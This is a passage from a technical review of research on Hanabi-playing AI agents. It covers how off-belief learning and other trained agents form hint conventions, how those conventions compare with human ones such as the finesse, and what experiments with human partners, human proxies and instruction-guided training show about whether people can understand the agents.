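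*2p review*, a comparison by a player called sodiumdebt, describes Referential Sieve and the H-Group's system as the two most common systems for two players. A few pairs using Referential Sieve could have made all 193 plays, because it uses such hints routinely. Fukushima and Puphal's categories record whether the played card was the newest, but not where it was relative to the touched card. An analyst could test this explanation by looking at colour hints that touch only slot 2. In Referential Sieve, such a hint means that the partner should play slot 3, if no hint has touched it, whereas a finesse-like signal would normally mean playing the newest untouched card.

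On either explanation, people successfully play cards that the hint didn't touch. But an outsider can read the finesse more easily than "play the card next to the red one", because most of the finesse follows from the players' aims and only the position of the missing card needs agreement. The other rule is just as short, but the choice of neighbour and the use of colours for this message are both arbitrary.

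Some plays after a hint to another card are weak evidence of indirect reference. In 43 of the human cases after a colour hint, earlier hints had already revealed the played card's colour. The gap for these cases was 50.5 points, compared with 26.3 for similar plays at level 5. Some players may have been responding late to the earlier hints.

People also play untouched cards when no hint came just before, usually after the partner plays or discards. Here the human gap is 29.4 points and level 5's is 24.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups may be inferring that their partner would have acted if the card were dangerous. At level 1, the gap for untouched cards is negative, probably because partners tend to hint playable cards, which leaves the untouched ones worse than the literal calculation assumes.

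### Taught conventions and the limits of off-belief learning

Human players seem to know their conventions before they start playing together. The gap was still 22.1 points among pairs who had played only one game together and whose players each appeared in no more than two games, compared with 26.6 among pairs with at least five games together. H-Group's *Learning Path* introduces finesses at the first of its 25 levels and self-finesses at the second, so even fairly new members may know them. The human results therefore come from people who have learned a system, and untaught players might use hints differently.

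People may also develop these conventions without being taught. Evan Chen recalls that he and his friends used some kind of finesse in their casual games before he began learning the H-Group's system in 2020. They otherwise mostly guessed and rarely got a perfect score.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that OBL agents lack indirect reference because each level interprets past moves as if the level below had made them. If the lower level never hints "3" to get a 2 played, a hint of "3" gives the next level no reason to play its newest card. They think agents trained this way may be unable to express such a hint at all, but they didn't test this explanation by changing the training method.

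They checked whether people simply reason more deeply than the agents by trying to reproduce the human gaps with a mixture of the gaps from the five levels. One number set the typical depth of reasoning, and in nearly every random sample of the data it reached the highest value they allowed. Adding a fixed 14.3 points to the categories where people exceed every level fitted the data much better, so more levels of the same kind might not produce the missing conventions.

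Some trained agents use arbitrary codes. Agent B in Bard and colleagues' experiments hinted "5" to get its partner to play their newest card, and BAD hinted "red" or "yellow" for the same purpose, sometimes when the hint didn't apply to that card. OBL was designed to avoid such codes. Fukushima and Puphal mapped only OBL agents' conventions, so we don't know how much ordinary self-play agents' conventions overlap with people's.

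### What happens when an agent can't use a convention

A large convention gap shows that players succeed at a kind of play more often than its literal risk predicts, but not how much they depend on that play. To measure that dependence, Fukushima and Puphal used the blocking method described earlier, which forces the agent to make its next-preferred move instead.

The first test stopped both level 5 players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint touched it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays happened one turn later instead. Cards touched by an earlier hint rose from 34% to 66% of all plays, and their gap rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points without any increase in failures. The hint still meant "play this card" after the forced delay.

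In a stricter test, the program blocked the agents from playing any card that had received only colour hints. This lowered the agents' score by 5.77 points, and the overall gap fell to 3.5. The agents replaced 40% of the blocked plays with discards.

Any blocking disrupts play, so Fukushima and Puphal blocked plays at random at three different rates and used the results to estimate how much random blocking would lower the score at other rates. As a check, they blocked three kinds of play that have almost no convention gap. The drops in score matched the estimates to within about a tenth of a point.

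In the earlier figures, blocking the most prominent category did hardly more harm than random blocking, even though that category made up 12.6% of level 5's plays, had a gap of about 57 points, and contributed a third of the overall gap. The most visible convention was therefore not the most important one for this agent.

Even when Fukushima and Puphal blocked the top eight categories together, many of the blocked plays moved to other categories. The share of plays using cards that had received only colour hints, and that the player had held for one turn since the last hint, rose from 1.5% to 16.3%.

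The joint block lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with 0.77 for the eight separate blocks combined. However, this comparison doesn't account for the fact that blocking more plays might do disproportionate damage even if none of them relied on a convention. After subtracting the estimated loss from random blocking, the joint block still lowered the score by 0.81 points, while the eight separate results added up to roughly zero. That supports the same conclusion, but the joint block was more frequent than any of the random ones, so Fukushima and Puphal had to extrapolate beyond the rates they had tested.

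The experiments also used agents that had finished training. With more training, they might have found better substitutes and lost less. Indirect reference was too rare at every OBL level to test this way.

### Partners from different levels

A convention works only if both partners use it, so the gap in one player's plays also depends on the other player. Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels to measure this effect.

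Agents from levels 2 to 5 were largely compatible. When level 2 and level 5 agents played together, their gaps were 13.4 and 14.0 points, whereas level 5's gap with copies of itself is 21.7. The two sides also had similar gaps in every other pairing among these levels. We would expect this if each level keeps most of the conventions of the level below and adds some of its own. The level 5 agent could then use only the conventions its partner's hints support.

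Level 5 agents had more difficulty with level 1 partners. A level 1 agent averaged 21.09 points with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with a level 5 agent, which kept treating colour hints as signals to play.

The lower-level agent always moved first in these games, which may explain some of the small differences between partners. But Fukushima and Puphal repeated the level 1 and level 5 pairing with 25 combinations of training runs, and the level 5 agent had the larger gap every time.

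### What clones of human play preserve

Researchers often use human proxies in place of human partners, so it matters whether a proxy reproduces people's rarer conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a simple imitator, or clone, on 1,700 games from the second human set. They trained another clone the same way on an equal amount of level 5 play, to show what imitation alone would lose.

When paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the level 5 clone scored zero in 97.2% of games. The researchers therefore paired each clone with a level 5 agent and measured only the clone's plays.

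The human clone had learned the shared colour convention. When a colour hint had just touched its newest card, its gap was 59.9 points, compared with 56.8 for level 5 agents. But when the colour hint had touched a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. For untouched newest cards, its gap was −32.0 points and 95.5% of the plays failed, although there were few such plays. The level 5 clone kept most of its original pattern, with a correlation of 0.929 across categories.

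Fukushima and Puphal conclude that imitation preserved the common conventions and lost the rare human ones. But their choice of partner could also explain the apparent loss of indirect reference, where a hint about one card is meant to get a different card played. Level 5 agents almost never hint this way, so a person who treated one of their hints as a finesse would probably play a bad card, and a perfect clone of that person would too. The level 5 clone's results don't rule this out, because its partner used the same conventions the clone had learned. A clearer test would give the clone of human play positions from human games in which a finesse had just occurred, and check whether it played the right card.

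More data may also help. The level 5 clone's correlation with the original rose to 0.967 with 20,000 games. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their human proxies on 147,621 games and refined them with self-play. Fukushima and Puphal didn't test whether those proxies respond to indirect references.

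## How well do people play with learned partners?

People can score well with some learned partners but don't always find them easy to understand. In one experiment, people scored about as well with an Other-Play agent as with a hand-written one, yet they clearly preferred the hand-written agent and said they understood it better. In a later experiment, off-belief learning (OBL) agents were among the partners people rated most highly.

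Scores and ratings don't directly measure whether a player knows what a hint means. A player can score well using only the literal content of hints, and a player who claims to understand a partner may still misread what the partner means.

### Hand-written partners that signal intent

In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (2017), Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba tested three hand-written agents with people. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and counted 2,040 games by 228 participants, each with a randomly chosen agent. The agent called Outer plays cards it knows are safe and gives informative hints. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular move from the person. Full also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

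These games test whether people can read a signal as they play. People took similar literal risks with all three agents, but 34.4% of their plays failed with Outer, compared with as few as 14.4% with an agent that signals intent. We would expect this if people understood what the agents were prompting them to do. But if hints mostly point to playable cards, a player who ignored the agent's intentions would also fail less often. The data are also uneven, because two people made 53% of the human plays and the median participant played only two games.

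In *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Liang, Proft and colleagues compared an agent that hints by implication with one that chooses hints to reduce the player's uncertainty. According to Fukushima and colleagues, participants completed 246 surveys. Of those who played with the first agent, 41% thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% for the second. This measures whether an agent's play seems human, which is only indirect evidence that people could read its hints.

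### Other-Play's first test with people

Hu and colleagues ran a small test with people in their 2020 paper on Other-Play. People averaged 15.8 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.2 with a self-play agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) point out that each person played only one game with each agent, that the games used only two decks, and that Hu and colleagues didn't consider how experienced the players were.

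The result suggests that removing colour labels from an agent's code makes the agent more compatible with people. It doesn't show how much of the code people understood, because the test recorded only scores.

The hand-written agents of 2017 and 2019 also averaged about 15 points with people. But the experiments used different players and conditions, so these averages can't show which agent is the best partner.

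### Similar scores, different impressions

Siu and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions. Both were among the strongest agents of their kind at the time. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

The 29 adult participants first learned the rules and played a short practice game. Each then played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The order of the agents varied between participants. After every game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I understand the agent's intentions". At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

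Scores didn't differ significantly between the two agents, so these results give no reason to think that people scored better with SmartBot. They also don't prove that the agents were equally good partners, because each played only 87 games, with a different deck each time.

People's opinions of the agents differed much more. Participants favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions comparing the agents. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They also said they understood it better and it understood them better. Only the question of which agent required more mental effort had no clear winner.

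Even people who scored much higher with the Other-Play agent preferred SmartBot. Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with the Other-Play agent, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The participant with the highest total across all six games chose the second strongest. The table below gives these four players' totals for three games with each agent, out of 75.

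| Participant | Other-Play | SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | strongest |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | strongest |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | strongest |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | second strongest |

These ratings are evidence of how understandable each agent seemed during play, but they aren't independent measurements of trust, skill and understanding. Participants also judged SmartBot to be the better Hanabi player, which the game scores don't support. Someone annoyed by an agent may have rated it lower on every question, including the ones about understanding.

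The answers about mental effort are also hard to interpret. Some participants said playing with the Other-Play agent took little effort because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and later saw no point in continuing to cooperate.

### Experienced players were the most critical

Siu and colleagues divided participants by self-rated experience on a scale of 1 to 7. They classed the 19 people who chose 6 or 7 as experts and the other ten as novices, so a "novice" could be fairly experienced.

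Experts and novices gave SmartBot similar ratings, but experts rated the Other-Play agent much lower. Their ratings of it differed by more than one standard deviation on teamwork, comfort, understanding the agent and being understood by it, and by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on whether the team was playing well. These comparisons treat each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people, which overstates their precision, but the differences are large.

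Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, which helps less when their partner is unpredictable. Experts also have more conventions to misapply. Under the conventions in the H-Group's guides, an experienced player may expect a hint to a card outside the chop (the next card to discard) to mean "play this". A beginner who takes the hint literally has less reason to be surprised when the partner doesn't follow that rule.

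Some of these expectations may be hard for players to put into words. Fukushima and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Sidji and colleagues (2023) that catalogued human conventions. An agent that breaks such an expectation may seem careless, even if the move makes sense under its own signalling code.

SmartBot's advantage with experts could therefore come from using conventions they already knew. If so, the advantage wouldn't prove that its conventions are easier for a newcomer to work out.

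Siu and colleagues also report that experience was significantly correlated with score for SmartBot (0.25) but not for the Other-Play agent (0.19). The difference between these correlations is far too small to show that human expertise is more useful with SmartBot.

### How a pair can score well without understanding each other

Players can earn much of a good score from the literal content of hints, without shared conventions. If the Other-Play agent tells Ben that a card is a 1 and then that it is blue, he can safely play it when the blue stack is empty, whatever the agent meant by choosing those hints. The agent can use his hints in the same way. Conventions would let them use fewer hint tokens.

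A misunderstanding may also hurt a person's opinion of the agent more than it hurts the score. Suppose Ben names green to get the agent to play a card, and the agent takes the hint as a signal to discard it. They may lose only a point or two, particularly if another copy of the card is left. But Ben has seen the agent do the opposite of what he wanted, and has little reason to expect his next hint to work.

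Siu and colleagues describe one such code, in which some Other-Play agents use colour hints to tell their partner to discard the fifth card. They think people would need to watch the agent extensively to learn it. Three games are probably too few, particularly for a rarer signal.

Scores rose between the first set of three games and the second, but players had a different agent in each set. The improvement therefore probably came more from practice with Hanabi or the software than from learning one agent's conventions. Scores also tended to rise within each set, perhaps partly because players were learning about their partner, but that trend wasn't quite statistically significant.

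### Off-belief learning agents with people

The same research group later tested whether people could like a learned partner as much as a hand-written one. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 241 people and eight agents. Three were OBL agents, from levels 1, 2 and 4. The others were an Other-Play agent, an agent trained with the Any-Play method, the hand-written programs SmartBot and HolmesBot, and an agent that moved at random.

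Participants watched a video explaining the rules and had to pass a test on them. They then played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing what kind of agent either was. The first game in each set was practice. Payment depended partly on the average score, so participants had a reason to cooperate even with a partner they disliked.

After each set, participants rated the agent on several statements. Siu and colleagues added six of these ratings to get a "teamwork rating". Two of the six were about whether the person and the agent understood each other's intentions, one was about whether the agent was predictable, and the rest were about teamwork, trust and future performance.

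People gave OBL agents some of the highest ratings and gave the Other-Play and Any-Play agents low ones. They also scored higher with OBL agents than with those two. These results show that people's dislike of the Other-Play agent in the 2021 experiment didn't extend to learned partners in general.

People may have liked OBL agents for the colour convention they share with experienced players, for their more literal play or for their skill. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

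The 2025 results don't fully match the earlier ones. In 2021, people clearly preferred SmartBot to the Other-Play agent. Siu and colleagues describe the two agents' 2025 ratings as comparable, but say that this largely supports their previous findings. The mix of players might explain the difference. Many participants in the larger 2025 experiment had never played Hanabi, and in 2021 mainly experts objected to the Other-Play agent.

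### What predicts people's ratings

Scores were only weakly related to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.20 when the random agent was left out, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Including the random agent, which played very badly and was very unpopular, raised the correlation to 0.35.

Scores in cross-play with agents from other training methods were no better at predicting people's ratings. Across all the agents except the random one, these scores had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.05). The Other-Play and Any-Play agents had the highest averages of the eight, at 16.4 and 16.1 points, while OBL level 4 averaged 13.5. Yet people rated the OBL agents more highly.

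Siu and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between one player's move and the partner's next move, which measures how closely the two are connected. People rated agents with moderate values highest. This suggests that people don't necessarily prefer a code in which each hint strongly determines the next move. But the comparison has only one value per agent, and the agents differed in many other ways, so the pattern could easily have another cause.

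The same problem makes the predictors hard to compare. Each agent's AI-only figures are averages over many games, while a person's score comes from three games and depends heavily on the decks. Noise usually lowers a measure's correlation, even if people care a lot about scoring well.

More direct evidence comes from a button that participants could press when they thought their partner's last move was questionable. Of the presses after a play, 43% followed a card that the agent should have known was unplayable. Of the presses after a discard, 13% followed a card that it should have known was playable. A person can recognise these as mistakes without knowing any conventions.

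That leaves most of the presses unexplained. Some may have marked ordinary misjudgements, and others may have marked sensible moves that followed a convention the participant couldn't read. Participants didn't have to give a reason, so we can't tell from the presses how often this happened.

### Comparing a learned partner with a person

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students each played two games with a hand-written agent called Piers, two with a learned Rainbow agent and, for comparison, two with another person. Players could communicate only through the game's hints. The experiment extends a 2024 pilot study that also compared a hand-written agent with a learned one.

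This Rainbow agent trained with Piers, whose rules came from human play, rather than with copies of itself. The researchers expected Rainbow to seem less transparent and predictable than Piers, because agents trained with a single partner often do badly with others.

After each pair of games, participants rated their partner on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the averages.

| Rating | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
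|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Partner's predictability | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The cooperativity scale includes questions about whether the partner made its aims clear and behaved predictably. People rated Piers as highly as a human partner only on predictability. Two games may be too few for a stranger's play to become predictable, even when both players reason in similar ways.

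Participants learned whether their partner was a person or an agent just before giving these ratings. This could have affected the small difference between the human partner and Piers. It doesn't explain the much larger difference between Piers and Rainbow, since participants knew that both were agents.

People's ratings of their own contribution hardly changed. Even with Rainbow, people felt they were doing their part, which suggests they mostly blamed the agent when cooperation was poor. But Hanabi gives players little choice about whether to cooperate, and Attig and colleagues think people may tend to view their own efforts favourably.

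One question on the cooperativity scale asked whether the partner could tell that the two players had different approaches. Participants were less confident answering it than any other question on the scale, and the researchers eventually removed it. It was one of the few questions about recognising a clash of conventions, and people apparently found this hard to judge from the moves alone.

Like the earlier experiments, this one measures how readable a partner seems during play. Rainbow had trained with Piers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a code learned in self-play would seem equally opaque. The ratings also can't distinguish a code that is hard to read from bad play. Attig and colleagues recommend comparing their scales with performance and error rates in future work.

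### Replacing people with human proxies

Experiments with people are slow, and participants vary in skill. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2) replaces the participants with human proxies, which are models trained to play like people. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server. Each research team registers its agent in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test.

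The researchers built each proxy in two stages. They first trained a clone to predict the next move in recorded human games. To make the clone more reliable, they then continued its training in self-play, while penalising it for moving too far from its original choices. In simplified form, the second stage minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(clone ‖ proxy)

where L is the usual self-play loss, which is lower for better play, and D measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's. The value of λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At 0, nothing would stop the proxy from inventing a new code. At 1, the proxy would have no reason to improve on the clone.

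In two-player games, the resulting proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the clones. The proxies almost never scored zero, while the clones did so in 11% and 18% of games.

Dizdarević and colleagues then checked whether the proxies still played like people. In games kept out of the training data, both proxies chose the same move as the person 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones. The person's move was among the proxy's top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information on the cards they played.

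These averages show that the proxies resemble people in common situations. A proxy could still miss a rare convention, such as a finesse, because errors there would have little effect on overall accuracy.

The table below shows how several agents scored with the two-player proxies under strict scoring. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with a varied group of self-play agents, including earlier versions of each.

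| Partner | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 |
| OBL level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |

The Other-Play agent's median is much higher than its mean, so it often did well but also had many very low scores. If its non-zero games averaged 20 points, about three games in ten must have scored zero. A person who played with such an agent might remember the zero-scoring games better than the successful ones.

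OBL agents were better partners than Other-Play agents for both the proxies and people. That supports using proxies to compare methods, although the proxies were trained only on games from players who follow the H-Group's conventions, while many participants in the 2025 experiment were beginners.

The ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play results each come from a single training run. This matters most for self-play, because another run might have produced conventions that work better or worse with the proxies.

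### Why a proxy can't measure understanding

A proxy's score shows whether two sets of conventions work together. Suppose an agent gives a hint about red and the proxy plays the red card. The proxy may have learned that a colour hint means "play", or earlier hints may already have made the play safe. The score is the same in both cases, and a proxy can't explain its choice as a person could.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a proxy might respond as badly to an understandable but unfamiliar hint as to an arbitrary one.

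After a game, people can also discuss a confusing hint, try a new reading of it or decide to give only literal hints from then on. The proxies take account of earlier moves within a game, and Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this lets them respond to an unfamiliar partner. But their training is finished, so they would learn nothing lasting about an agent's conventions even from 1,000 games with it.

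A model of human games probably doesn't reproduce frustration either. Siu and colleagues point out that such models may not capture how people change their effort or strategy after losing trust in a partner. The participant who stopped seeing any point in cooperating might have played quite differently from a model in the same position.

Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check on their proxies is to have people play with them. That would show whether the proxies feel like human partners, but researchers would still need a separate test of whether people understand a particular agent's signalling conventions.

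### Asking people what a hint means

A direct test could pause a recorded game after a hint and ask the participant what the partner will do next. This would be most useful in positions where the literal reading and the agent's convention suggest different moves. For example, agent B's partner almost always plays its newest card after a red hint. If a red hint touches only slot 2, a participant who expects the partner to play the touched card would probably be wrong.

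Researchers could compare people's predictions with the agent's actual moves and with the predictions of someone who knew only the rules. Asking people to explain their predictions would help distinguish correct readings from lucky guesses, and asking how confident they were would reveal conventions that seem clear but mislead them.

In their experiments, Siu and colleagues (2021, 2025) and Attig and colleagues (2026) measured understanding through ratings. These ratings can show that people find one agent clearer than another, but not which hints they read correctly.

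These three experiments also didn't teach participants the agents' codes before play. Experienced players don't usually start with a partner this way. Siu and colleagues note that people often agree on conventions before a game and review their play afterwards. A fairer test of whether people can learn a code would give one group a short written guide to it and another group only the rules, then compare the groups' predictions and scores.

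Agent B's code would suit this test because its colour hints should be much easier to learn than its hint of "2". If participants could repeat the guide but still chose the wrong slot during play, the code would be explainable but too hard to use.

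## Can agents be trained to use conventions that people understand?

Researchers have trained agents to use conventions that people can follow, but mostly by choosing conventions people already know or by telling people the rule. In one small experiment, people averaged about 8 points with agents whose rule they hadn't seen and about 19 with agents whose rule they had read.

### Training an agent to follow an instruction

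The written guide proposed above has a close precedent. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) trained each agent to fit a short instruction in plain English, then showed that instruction to some of its human partners. The colour instruction tells the agent to play the specific cards whose colour its partner names, and suggests that it hint colours at other times. The rank instruction is the same, with rank in place of colour. Both are based on strategies people use, in which one kind of hint marks cards to play and the other marks cards to save.

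The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model, to turn each instruction into a preference for certain moves. They gave it the instruction, a description of the partner's last move and a possible reply, and asked whether the agent should make that reply. They did this for all 3,852 combinations before training began. The questions left out the rules and the rest of the position, so GPT-3.5 couldn't have played the game well by itself.

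The agent learned by estimating how many points each move would lead to, and chose the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ ln p(a)

where Q(a) is the estimated score after move a, p(a) is the probability that the language model's answers give to that move, and λ sets how much those answers matter. In the main version, a move with the answer "yes" was e times as probable as one with the answer "no", so a "yes" was worth λ points. Hu and Sadigh started λ at 0.15 and halved it at regular intervals, to less than 0.01 by the last fifth of training. The instruction could therefore rarely override a move that was clearly better. It mainly decided between moves that were about equally good, which is where chance would otherwise have chosen the convention.

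Training started from an OBL level 1 agent, so there were no existing conventions to undo.

Following an instruction barely lowered self-play scores. The colour agents averaged 23.78 points and the rank agents 23.92, compared with 23.96 for agents trained the same way without an instruction. Agents from separate runs with the same instruction also averaged about 23.8 points when paired with each other.

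To see how closely the agents followed their instructions, Hu and Sadigh made conditional action tables. The colour agents mostly used colour hints to prompt plays and the rank agents mostly used rank hints, while the uninstructed agents used a mixture. But an agent might respond to a hint by playing a card that the hint didn't touch, so they also checked what the agents knew about each card they played. The instructed agents relied much more on the kind of information their instruction favoured. All the agents knew something about at least 98% of the cards they played, so signals to play a completely unknown card must have been rare.

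However, each instruction describes only part of the code. All the agents concentrated on hinting and playing the newest card, which neither instruction mentions. The colour instruction also doesn't explain what a rank hint means.

### What happened when people saw the instruction

Ten people each played with three agents in random order: an uninstructed agent, a colour agent and a rank agent. Each person saw the instruction for either the colour agent or the rank agent, but not both. The table uses strict scoring.

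| Agent | Average score | Games that ended with a third lost life |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

With so few games, the averages have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, but the benefit of seeing the instruction is too large to attribute to chance. People also rated the agents as easier to understand and more predictable when they had seen the instruction. They gave an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that the agent's strategy satisfied the instruction.

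The instructed agents were no easier to play with than the uninstructed one when people had to guess the rule. Their codes seem to have been explainable, but too hard for a stranger to work out during a game.

Nobody in the experiment described the uninstructed agent's code to its partners, so some of the 11-point benefit might have come from having any accurate explanation, even of a code that had developed by chance. But an agent that mixes colour and rank hints would probably need a longer explanation, and training an agent to fit a sentence ensures that a short explanation exists.

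These problems barely showed in games between agents. The uninstructed agents averaged between 21 and 22 points when paired with the instructed ones, about twice what they scored with people.

The exact wording of the instruction mattered little. A simpler version led the language model to answer about 3% of the questions wrongly, but agents trained on those answers still averaged at least 23.7 points when paired with agents trained on the original ones. An instruction can apparently steer a convention while it is forming but does little to change one that has already formed. When Hu and Sadigh added the preferences to an agent that had finished training, its score with a rank agent rose only from 21.13 to 21.30.

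### Staying close to recorded human play

Recorded games can replace the instruction. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate the players in about 235,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. They then used this imitator to keep a stronger agent close to human play, with a formula like the one above, where p(a) is the imitator's probability for a move.

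Suppose the imitator gives one move ten times the probability of another. The agent chooses the less likely move only if that move's estimated score is higher by at least λ × ln 10, or about 2.3λ points. When λ is 10, this is 23 points, so the agent almost always does what the imitator would do. When λ is 0.1, an advantage of a quarter of a point is enough.

The method, piKL3, has three steps:

- The program improves the imitator by search, which means trying out possible moves in simulated games. It uses values of λ around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to produce players of different strengths, and trains a new model to imitate them all.
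- A second agent learns to play well with that model. Here λ is 0.1, so the original imitator mostly decides between moves of similar value.
- During real games, the second agent also searches before each move, but departs from its first choice only for a large gain. This is meant to prevent serious mistakes in positions that didn't come up in training.

The imitator averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself. The improved models averaged 21.8 to 22.7, and the agent from the second step averaged 23.0 to 23.3 when playing with them. Staying close to human play therefore still produced scores with little room for improvement, but it required a very large set of games. Generating the data for the first step also took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors.

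Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with 56people. Each person played one game with piKL3, one with a simpler agent and one with a human expert. The simpler agent had been trained to play well with the original imitator, but not to stay close to human play. The players didn't know who their partners were and couldn't discuss conventions.

| Players | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
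|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All 56, including two newcomers | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

A human partner isn't necessarily easier to understand. Beginners and intermediate players scored lower with an expert than with either agent, perhaps because the experts used conventions those players didn't know. Experts did much better with each other than with the agents. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a few well-known convention systems that experts can recognise and follow, and note that these experts mostly play on sites other than Board Game Arena. An agent trained on recorded games learns the conventions of the people who played them, but it may later play with different people.

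The small overall difference between the two agents could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, experts alternated between the agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent, and got the full 25 points in 32% and 23% of games respectively. Both results favour piKL3, but neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level. Both agents had learned from human games, so neither experiment measures how much human data helps.

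The results are also only scores, so we don't know how well people understood the agents' hints. Training an agent to stay close to an imitator can't preserve a convention that the imitator never learned, which is a particular risk for rare conventions such as the finesse.

### Adding human conventions to the list of moves

In *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024) added conventions from the H-Group's guides to the actions an agent can choose. The agent can still choose any ordinary move, or it can choose a step of a named convention. Each step has a condition that determines when it is available and a rule that turns it into an ordinary move.

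For example, one H-Group convention says that when a hint touches two cards and neither is on the chop, the partner should play the newer one. Suppose Ben has two such red cards and the newer one is playable:

- The condition for the first step is met, so "start this convention" appears among Ann's choices.
- If Ann chooses it, the program names red to Ben. It doesn't tell him which convention she chose.
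- Ben's program recognises that the hint fits the convention, so "continue this convention" appears among his choices.
- If Ben chooses it, the program plays the newer red card. He can also decline and do something else.

The agents are given the conventions and have to learn when to use each one. The three-player version has 13 conventions, totalling 21 steps. Bredell and colleagues added the conventions to Rainbow, one of the methods that Bard and colleagues had used, and trained ten agents for each number of players. The table gives strict scores for Bredell and colleagues' best agents and for Bard and colleagues' ordinary Rainbow agents.

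| Players | Ordinary Rainbow, self-play | With conventions, self-play | With conventions, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.64 | 20.65 | 17.02 |
| 3 | 18.71 | 20.32 | 18.60 |
| 4 | 18.00 | 20.09 | 18.56 |
| 5 | 15.26 | 19.05 | 17.69 |

Human conventions raised the agents' scores in larger groups and didn't lower them with two players. The agents also learned faster, needing about a fifth of the training with two players. But they scored only about 20 points, well below the 24 that the strongest self-play agents reach, so these results don't show how human conventions would affect a stronger agent's score.

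Bredell and colleagues compare the two-player cross-play score of 17.02 with 2.91 for ordinary Rainbow agents. The improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to judge from these figures. The 2.91 comes from earlier work and has a standard error of 1.67, while the 17.02 comes from pairing the best two of the ten new agents. The low baseline is also surprising because the Rainbow codes in Bard and colleagues' tables were so similar.

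Even with the same list of conventions, two-player scores fell by more than 3 points in cross-play, possibly because the agents chose a convention only about 70% of the time. Their other moves were ordinary ones, which could have acquired different meanings in each training run. A partner sees the same "red" hint whether or not the agent is using a convention, so someone who knew the list might play the newer red card when the agent had named red for an unrelated reason.

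The agents also had trouble learning some conventions, particularly discarding from the chop. Bredell and colleagues think this is because Rainbow has no memory, so it can't learn the value of a habit whose benefits come much later. A human partner would expect the agent to discard its chop, and might use hints to protect the wrong card. The researchers tested the agents only with each other, so we don't know how often people would be misled.

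Conventions that researchers write themselves may also be hard to guess. Bredell and colleagues wrote their own for a smaller version of the game, with two colours and two cards per hand. Under one of their rules, naming a partner's 5 when the score is below 7 means that the partner should discard it. An H-Group player would normally take that hint to mean they should keep the card.

Giving an agent's convention the same name as a human one isn't enough for people to understand it either. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to steer just one of two Hanabi agents towards a convention, such as saving 5s or discarding the chop. But it defines the chop as the newest card that no hint has touched, whereas the H-Group uses the oldest. A person who knew only the name and assumed the H-Group's definition would protect the wrong card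 in the agent's hand.

### Hints that resemble what they mean

A hint's meaning can also be easy to guess because the hint resembles what it refers to. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) introduced the card game hint-guess to study this. Each card has two features, such as a number and a letter. One of the guesser's cards is the target, and only the hinter knows which. The hinter names a card in their own hand, and the guesser tries to pick the target.

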